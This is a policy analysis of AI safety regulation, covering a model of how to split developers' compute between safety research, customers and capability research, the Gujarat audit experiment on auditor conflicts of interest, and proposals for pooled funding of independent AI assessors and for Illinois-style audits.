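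Judging from Anthropic's accounts, a 70% minimum would probably give customers much more compute than they have now, but they would later have to wait longer for better models. The developer could earn money from the extra customer compute, which makes the rule easier to bear than a simple ban on training.

A developer could evade a customer minimum by having an outside firm use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back. The records would show this training work as customer service. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check that customers really used the compute reported as theirs. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

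The safety minimum is harder to police because of capability spillover, and the group doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could separate safety research from capability research. The group would therefore make developers publish what they do with the safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

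If a company has to publish the code behind its safety experiments, it will keep its best production code out of them and learn less about its best models. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask the auditors for more exceptions. It starts with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if the company spent all of it on capabilities, and raises this to perhaps 25% once the rules seem to work. The group would like the government and companies to test a minimum of 5% to 20% straight away.

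The starting minimum of 5% would add little safety compute at a company like Anthropic, which probably uses about 4% of its compute for safety already. It would mostly change how much the company published. A 25% minimum would require about six times as much safety compute as the company uses now. A developer could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which would then presumably choose the projects.

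The group has doubts about fixed shares because it thinks they would slow AI progress mainly at the early, less dangerous levels of capability, and it would rather have the extra time later. It would prefer a direct limit on risk, set by independent assessors, if a government could run such a system well. However, fixed shares are easier to audit and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

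### How Gan models the choice

Gan considers a smaller change than the AI Futures Project proposes. Suppose a regulator wants more safety compute but will let customers lose only a limited amount of service. Should the compute come from customers or from capability research?

His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At each moment the company divides its compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers:

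x + s + i = 1

The total, K, doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at a pace that depends on how much compute goes to research:

pace of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

The term φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models help with the research. The pace rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. If the company cut its research share from 50% to 25%, the period would last about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because a slower company reaches the later stages with more compute.

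Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly growth of knowledge = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

When the safety share is 5%, the bracket equals 1 and a year of research adds about 1.03 units. The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute.

Knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step up to a stronger model. A year of safety research at the starting share multiplies both by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.39, that probability is 75%.

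In this model, slowing capability research can raise or lower the risk. The company spends more months with each dangerous AI system, but it also learns more about safety before building the next one. If safety research produced no knowledge, a company with a smaller research share would face more total danger, because it would be exposed for longer without becoming any better at safety.

The value of customer services is the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality, with a small discount for later services. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

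### What customers can pay for

Gan starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% with customers, and assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe. If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, their share falls to 35.2% and safety's share rises to 14.77%. Customers lose about 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value of their services, because that value is proportional to the square root of compute.

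| Share of compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% |
| Capability research pays | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Nearly tripling the safety share makes safety knowledge grow about 36% faster and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Capability research still has half of the compute, so every new level of capability arrives on the original date.

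Taking the same total amount of compute from customers reduces the probability of catastrophe more if the company does the safety work early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the time capability reaches its halfway point, around month 15 of 18. This lowers the probability to 51.0%. A much simpler schedule, which gives safety 25.8% of compute for roughly the first 12 months and 5% after that, lowers it almost as much, to 52.1%.

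Early on, a company has fewer chips and worse models, so giving a percentage point of its compute to safety work takes less service away from customers. Early safety work also protects against more of the danger, because three quarters of the modeled hazard falls in the second half of capability development, which takes only the last three months. A pledge that lets a company leave most of its safety compute until the final year, as one reading of OpenAI's does, would let it delay the work until it takes more service away from customers and protects against less of the danger.

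The result depends on safety research being equally productive throughout the period. The AI Futures Project expects later time to be much more valuable because smarter AI systems could help with alignment, and OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated researcher first followed similar logic. According to Gan, compute for safety research should grow relative to compute for customers only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. He assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive. If they helped safety research even half as much, it would pass that threshold, and the case for doing it early would be considerably weaker.

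### What capability research can pay for

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Customers keep their compute, but they wait longer for each model improvement and for the end of the period, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research and can give that compute to them.

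The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, a benefit that taking compute from customers lacks. A point taken from research therefore reduces the cumulative hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers. Whether this is worth it depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use at the end.

| One point of compute moved to safety | Taken from customers | Taken from research, if customers can use the freed compute | Taken from research, if they cannot |
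|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Reduction per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed compute, their share rises from 45% to 95% at the end of the period, with the other 5% staying in safety. Taking compute from capability research would delay that increase, so taking it from customers sacrifices less. If customers cannot use more than their original 45%, finishing sooner benefits them little, and taking compute from research sacrifices less.

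The funding threshold is the customer share of compute at which taking compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from research. Taking it from research loses less if the finished model's services would be worth less than 1.343 times the slowed model's. Customers have 35.2% of compute just before the end, and service value grows with the square root of compute, so the threshold is 35.2% × 1.343², or about 63.5%. Above the threshold, the compute should come from customers, and below it, at least part should come from research.

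Whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research makes less difference than the threshold might suggest, at least when the service budget is small. If customers cannot use the freed compute, cutting research to 40.7% lowers the probability of catastrophe to 54.8%, compared with 57.7% when the compute comes only from customers. When the company can also vary the shares over time, the lowest probabilities are 50.1% and 51.0%, respectively. Doing the safety work early therefore matters more than which budget supplies the compute.

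Gan also shows how easily a model like this can exaggerate the benefits of slowing research. In one version, a company that has finished the takeoff period must go back to giving customers 45% of its compute, while a company still in that period can give them 93%. The gains from delay then appear to offset its losses, and the probability of catastrophe appears to fall to 38.6%. This improvement results from the different limits and disappears when both companies face the same one.

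### What moves the threshold

The 63.5% figure is sensitive to several assumptions with little evidence behind them. In the table, "depends" means the cheaper source depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

| Change to the model | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
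| Progress responds weakly to compute | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Progress responds in proportion to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
| Extra services lose value faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra services lose value more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Depends |

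A threshold above 95% means that research is cheaper even if customers could use everything that safety leaves them.

Losing one percentage point of the company's compute delays research less when research starts with a larger share, because the point is a smaller part of what it has. The delay is also smaller if progress responds weakly to compute. In the baseline, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, while in the weak case it raises the pace by about half. The compute should come from research in every case if research starts with more than about 64% of the company's compute, and from customers in every case if research starts with less than 42%.

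If extra services lose value quickly, taking compute from customers who already have little of it does more harm, and the compute they gain at the end is worth less to them. Gan cites estimates that a 1% fall in the price of using language models raises their use by just over 1% in the short run, whereas his square-root formula implies a 2% rise. A formula that matched a rise of about 1.1% would raise the threshold to almost 60,000%, so the compute should come from capability research whatever happens to demand. He notes that people may respond more strongly over a longer period, but the available evidence is far from his baseline and favours taking the compute from capability research.

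The size of the service budget matters for a similar reason. Customers lose more from each further point of compute they give up. With a service budget of 30.2%, they are left with only 22% of the company's compute, and by then taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss, even if they could use all the freed compute.

| Service budget | Only customers pay | Research may also pay, customers can use freed compute | Research may also pay, customers cannot use more |
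|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The last three columns give the lowest probabilities of catastrophe he found. With a larger budget, the best schedules cut research mostly at the start of the period. An early cut delays every later step, which gives safety researchers more time before each one, and the extra months pass while models are not yet very dangerous.

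These budgets look large because Gan measures them against 18 months of service, when the company has relatively little compute. The 11.5% budget is less than 0.4% of the services customers would receive over five years, and the 30.2% budget is about 1%. Someone who believed that the probability of catastrophe was 75% would surely accept losing 1% of five years' services to reduce it. For budgets above 30.2%, some of the compute should come from capability research, even in the case most favourable to finishing quickly. The conclusion that the compute should come from customers therefore depends on a regulator being very reluctant to reduce their service.

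### Why Anthropic's accounts point to capability research

At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not serve paying customers. Gan argues that when this share is above 64%, extra compute for safety should always come from capability research rather than from customers, so he concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability work. In 2025 the share was at least 62%, and at that share strong demand would have made it better to take the compute from customers.

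He also cites Anthropic's statements to investors that customers had wanted more compute than it could supply, and that it was "first and foremost a research lab". He infers that the company values using compute for research above the money it could earn by selling it to customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of competitors. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value the research less and would cut it before making customers wait longer.

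Safety research probably accounts for about 4 points of the 73%. If free users and other internal use account for more than another 5, capability research's share could be below 64%. The shares are also changing quickly, but the model keeps them fixed at their starting values for the whole period.

The evidence on how customers respond to prices supports the same conclusion better, because it moves the threshold so far that a difference of a few points in the accounts would not matter. But it also has problems, and a regulator could not learn from either kind of evidence how much losing a given amount of compute would slow Anthropic's research.

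### How much the risk figures depend on one scenario

Gan took the 18-month period and the 75% probability from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". He treats 75% as the top of a range. Funding safety early with compute taken from customers reduces a starting probability of 25% to 13.8%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. The threshold stays at 63.5% in each case because changing the starting probability scales the danger by the same factor whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research.

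Gan needed another number to set the productivity of safety research. In the same example, the risk falls from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan instead uses 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which safety research continues and the supply of compute stops growing. He then sets the productivity so that the model gives this result.

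The substitution could make safety compute look more effective than it is. The AI Futures Project expects its system to work partly by making companies withdraw a misaligned model or choose safer designs, which is different from doing another year of research. If those measures account for much of the improvement, safety research is less productive than Gan's model implies. When Gan assumes that the pause would reduce the risk only to 50%, the best schedule that takes compute from customers leaves a 58.1% probability of catastrophe instead of 51.0%. If the pause would reduce the risk to 30%, the probability is 43.2%.

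Much lower productivity can also change where the compute should come from. At a tenth of the baseline, safety researchers gain so little from extra time that taking a point of compute from capability research reduces the danger less than taking a point from customers. The threshold falls to 38.2%, and the compute should then come from customers even if they could not use the compute freed at the end.

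The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the most capable models remain dangerous afterwards, the same safety share reduces risk far less. In one such case, the probability of catastrophe is 99.98% without a change in policy and 99.25% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. The threshold barely changes, so the comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research is more reliable than the estimates of how much risk either could remove.

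### A fixed stock and a company without profits

The two sources of compute are alternatives only because Gan treats the total as fixed, assuming that K grows at the same rate whatever the rule does to the company's sales. That growth rate, a doubling every six months, matches the rise in Anthropic's spending on compute over the year to mid-2026, when Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers. A company that had to take compute from paying customers would have less revenue to spend on chips, unless it could raise its prices enough to compensate. A company that expected much of its compute to sit idle after the takeoff period would also have a reason to order less.

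The model measures services by an index of value rather than in money, so the loss it assigns to customers is a loss of service. The financial loss could fall on the developer, which makes fewer sales, or on customers, who pay more for the remaining compute. The model assumes that the scheme leaves the company's total compute unchanged, but it doesn't establish whether anyone's budget would change.

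The model uses the 12-month limit on delay in place of competitors that respond to the regulated company. The limit does not affect the main results, because none of the best consistent schedules delays progress by more than about five and a half months, but competition could still change how companies behave. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies and finds that requiring each to use 25% of its compute for safety reduces the risk from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on their research shares reduces it to 4.1%. The common limit would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, a much longer delay than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could manage on its own.

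### When safety work also makes models more able

Any rule about compute shares requires someone to distinguish between compute used for serving customers, for safety research and for capability research. Gan tests cases where compute is labeled correctly but safety research also speeds up capabilities, with each unit of safety compute advancing them as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research compute would.

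He supposes the regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it has spillovers, and whether the danger continues afterwards. The regulator picks the shares that, in their worst case, come closest to what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with fixed shares.

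Uncertainty about productivity has little effect on the probability of catastrophe. In the ten cases without spillover, the chosen shares keep that probability within 0.15 percentage points of the informed choice at the 11.5% budget. Spillover can widen the gap to 5.9 points if customers can use the freed compute. Finding out whether spillover exists would eliminate that gap, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

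The loss comes from being too cautious with customers' services. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less than the regulator allowed. A regulator who knew this could have taken more compute from them and reduced the probability of catastrophe from 58.7% to about 53.2%. Spillover does not make the chosen rule much more dangerous, since the probability with the same shares would be 58.1% without it. A regulator who was less concerned about customers' services would care less about this loss.

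Gan's exercise leaves out the relabelling that worries the AI Futures Project, because it assumes the regulator has correct labels. When he measures the value of knowing about spillover, he also assumes that this knowledge is free and perfect. A real regulator would have to work out the spillover from projects that do both safety and capability research, using records that companies do not yet keep.

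Spillover would matter more under the AI Futures Project's minimums because so little capability research would remain. The project assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research, which is the same one-fifth rate. Without spillover, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% would lengthen the takeoff period in Gan's model from 18 months to about 33. Spillover would shorten that to about 28 months, removing a third of the delay. Neither source measured the one-fifth rate, but a regulator who started with a 5% safety minimum could try to measure it before raising the minimum.

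## Changing who pays and chooses the assessor

The compute rules in the previous section work only if someone outside the company checks what it reports. A developer usually chooses its outside assessor and often pays it too, so an assessor that finds a serious problem may lose its next contract. One remedy is to route the payment through a pool whose managers choose the assessor. The most direct test of this idea took place in Indian factories.

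### Why an assessor may go easy on its client

Suppose a developer pays a testing firm $1 million a year, and the firm finds that the developer's newest model is unsafe. If the firm reports this, the developer may hire a more lenient one next year. The public would benefit from the warning but pays the firm nothing. Even if the developer never asks for a favourable report, any firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be known as lenient.

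The usual example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. After the collapse, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Auditors still depended on those clients for audit fees, and inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for careless, box-ticking work.

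AI assessors may be more exposed to conflicts of interest than large accounting firms. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many are small, so one developer's contract can make up much of their income. Their staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to get a job at one. Sending the fee through a pool would remove the dependence on a single developer's contract, but staff could still have shares or job prospects at a developer.

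Defenders of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors argue that an assessor caught hiding a danger would lose its reputation and all its clients. That threat works best when outsiders can find out what the assessor missed, which they often can't do with an AI model. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, auditors got away with false pollution reports for years.

### The Gujarat experiment

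In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Private firms audited the plants in the experiment. They were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who cheated. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

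Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
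| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment per audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Repeat checks | Little oversight | A second team rechecked 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks, coming unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew their readings might be checked. In the second year the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

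Near the end of the second year, the second team also checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that it might. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of dust readings from boiler chimneys as above the limit, while the second team found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the second team's. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings just below the limit, which would attract less attention than very low ones.

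The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped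 the highest 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its utilities. When a plant was less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. So accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

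### Who filled the pool

The pool in Gujarat held money that the researchers had raised for the study, and plants under the new rules did not pay for their audits. The experiment therefore showed what happened when plants lost control over the choice of auditor, but it did not strictly test a rerouted payment. Whether plants would have paid into the pool willingly, or used their payments to influence it, remains untested by this study.

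The pool also paid almost twice the usual price. If it had only collected what plants already paid, it would have had about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit cost around 40,000. Auditors would have had to lose money or skip measurements, as many apparently did under the old rules. The scheme would therefore probably have failed if it had not been allowed to raise the plants' total spending. The same could happen with AI if developers now pay for brief, shallow assessments and a pool has to buy thorough ones with the same money.

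Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including part of the cleanup cost, and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

The study also could not show how much the central pool contributed to the result. Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if the money came from a pool. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing better work, or pass it back to the plant as a bribe.

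Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments started, while plants under the old rules showed no such jump. The payments probably made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise them separately, so something else may have changed at the same time. Repeat checks and accuracy pay may have produced most of the Gujarat result, so it does not show that a pool alone would work.

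Gujarat later extended the reform to the whole state. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped pay for the evaluation, the board approved the changes in 2012 and issued the revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, set fees and repeat checks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed cost and that software assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. According to a grant record on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, auditors are paid centrally. The statewide scheme is much closer to a rerouted payment than the two-year trial, which used outside money. But neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives a rate of false reports for the statewide scheme, so the 80% fall comes only from the trial.

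3ie attributes the adoption partly to unusual local politics. A court had ordered the audits, citizens were protesting against pollution, and industry and auditors agreed with the board that the old system did not work. AI developers have less reason to agree, since some may be content with their current assessments.

### A fund for assessing AI models

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025, modeled on the German inspection association TÜV. TÜV began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 business owners set up a body to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to set up a similar body for AI before the first disaster.

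Under the plan, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and charities could add to this. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would need a record of finding flaws in AI systems and good security of their own. They would switch to assessing a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

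They estimate a contribution of $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top firms. They compare this to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

Capital spending has since grown a lot. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year.

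| Capital spending counted | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|
| $19 billion (one firm, low end of the 2025 range) | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion (one firm, high end) | $50 million |
| $725 billion (four firms, all 2026 plans) | $363 million |
| $363 billion (half of the 2026 plans) | $181 million |
| $72.5 billion (a tenth of the 2026 plans) | $36 million |

The four firms would owe about $360 million only if all their capital spending counted. The plan covers only spending related to general-purpose AI, but the firms also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon builds warehouses. Each firm would have to decide how much of a shared data centre to count and would have a reason to choose a low figure.

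A contribution based on capital spending would also miss developers that rent their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. The companies that own the buildings and chips would owe it instead, and might or might not pass it on to the developers. If Anthropic instead paid 0.05% of its spending on compute and infrastructure, it would owe about $4.5 million for the first half of 2026, when that spending was $8.95 billion.

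Most of the fund's income would probably be new money. If a company already spends $3 million a year on outside assessors and its contribution is $50 million, at most $3 million of that is redirected, and its total spending rises by at least $47 million. The company could easily afford this, since the contribution is 0.05% of its capital spending, but the plan is not budget-neutral for developers.

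A fund of $360 million might also struggle to find enough assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per technical post, employing 300 people would cost about $105 million a year. The fund could pay for more compute and longer tests immediately, but training more assessors would take several years.

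### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The audits begin in January 2028 and apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026).

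Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. A developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still replace an auditor after a critical one. Gujarat's old rules made plants change auditors after three years, but auditors still lied. The Illinois audit provisions set no such limit and don't require a second team to repeat any of the work.

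The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. In Gujarat the audit report went to both the plant and the regulator, whereas in Illinois the developer receives the report and sends the state a redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

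Qualified auditors will be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the law calls for a profession that does not exist. Scarcity could help auditors resist pressure at first, because a developer with only two or three candidates can't easily threaten to switch auditors, but it would also make random assignment less useful.

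The fee is new spending for a developer that does not already commission such an audit. Once developers have to pay it, Illinois could redirect it at little extra cost to them. The state could keep a list of approved auditors, assign one to each developer and collect the fee itself. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it will have a way to collect the money. The fee might still have to rise, as it did in Gujarat, if developers would otherwise have bought cheap audits.

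### Voluntary arrangements

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but the six companies signed it voluntarily. If each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, the conflict of interest will be the same as in Illinois, but there will be no statute to enforce the auditor's access.

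Developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI pledged to match it. OpenAI chose the four organisations for its first round of embedded assessments. Developer fees or charitable grants can fund an embedded evaluator, but in both cases the developer decides whom to admit.

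Evaluators could reduce some of the pressure by refusing developers' fees altogether. Donors would then pay, and the developer's spending would not rise. A ban on fees would also have to cover free compute and model access, which are worth money to an evaluator and which a developer can withdraw. A strict ban would leave evaluators dependent on philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too small and unpredictable to support the field.

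METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, relies on disclosure to address evaluators' financial dependence on developers. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change who pays or can dismiss the evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits than most developers now allow, covering a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. Several of them work for organisations that already carry out assessments and would probably gain from more demand. They list alternatives to payment by the developer: payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and fees from business customers. They recommend none of these because they think there is too little evidence on which would work best, and they call for urgent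 research.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Is the payment new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Yes, unless it replaces an existing audit |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Yes, for companies without such an auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer or donors | Developer | Depends on whether they replace earlier assessments |
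| Evaluators that refuse fees | Donors | Evaluator, if the developer agrees | Not for the developer |
| AEF-1 | No change | No change | No payment involved |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Left open | Left open | Depends on the model chosen |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers and charities | The fund | Mostly |

Of these, only the AI Assessment Fund would definitely take the choice away from the developer, and no company has to join it.

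### Whether developers could capture the pool

A pool stops one developer from rewarding or punishing its own assessor, but the developers together may still control the pool. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an industry body start their fund and that companies help write the rules for who qualifies as an assessor. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the fund's income, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share. The FDA's pooled fees from drug makers have a similar weakness, because the agency has to negotiate with the industry before each renewal.

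A pool could also make assessors more cautious. An assessor that offends a client today can look for another, but offending the managers of a single fund could lose it the whole market. If those managers worried about keeping contributors happy, assessors would soon learn which findings were unwelcome.

Making the contributions compulsory would stop contributors from threatening to leave, and random assignment would give the pool's managers less influence over who assesses whom. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers could treat the state's 42 audit firms as roughly interchangeable. But AI assessors are few and specialised. Apollo Research mainly studies deception by models, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a pool could not sensibly assign them to jobs at random. Its managers would have to use judgement, at least until the field grew.

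Changing assessors often would also waste effort, because an outsider needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a lot about each client. A pool could assign an AI assessor for perhaps three years, then move it to another developer. The developer would have more time to befriend the assessor but still could not dismiss it.

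The risk of capture is a good reason to design a pool carefully, but not to let the developer keep choosing its assessor, because the developer already has more control over its assessor than it would have over a shared fund.

### Whether access matters more than money

The more serious objection is that a developer can influence an assessor without paying it. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessors can only send questions to a model and study its answers, and rarely get access more than a few weeks before release. The deepest assessments Brundage and colleagues know of involved some internal documents, versions of models with fewer safeguards, the models' written reasoning and one staff interview. Developers decide what access to give, so an assessor that publishes an embarrassing finding may not see the next model.

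A pool would not remove this pressure, because an assessor with a guaranteed income or grant funding could still soften its report to protect its access. Koivula and Tlaie recognise the problem and want to sanction companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund has few sanctions available. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to all the material they reasonably need, although developers can restrict copying and note-taking, and they still choose the auditor. A law that combined this right of access with a pool's power to choose the assessor would deal with assessors' dependence on developers for both work and access.

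Gujarat's experiment also depended on access to the plants. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the sample submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed the rule did not apply to them.

Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests, but it would need the same model version and settings. Brundage and colleagues describe developers changing models during an evaluation, and published reports that leave out details needed to repeat the work. Developers would have to keep a frozen copy of each tested model, which is possible, but they would have to agree to it or be legally required to do it.

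Other parts of an audit don't involve measurements like pollution readings. Two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, and paying them to match each other would reward agreement instead of accuracy. For this kind of work, Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees American financial auditors.

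Honest reports also need to have consequences for the companies audited. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was likely to close them or cut off their power. In Illinois, the largest penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for every developer that must have an audit.

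## Spending charges on developers on safety research

The AI Assessment Fund would collect money from developers to pay for testing. Other proposals would charge them to fund safety research. Such earmarked charges can cost the treasury nothing, but a charge that discourages the activity it taxes will also raise less money for research.

### A fee for each large training run

Some AI disasters could be too large for any company or private insurer to pay for. A developer that could never pay the damages has little reason to fear a lawsuit. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against such disasters. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

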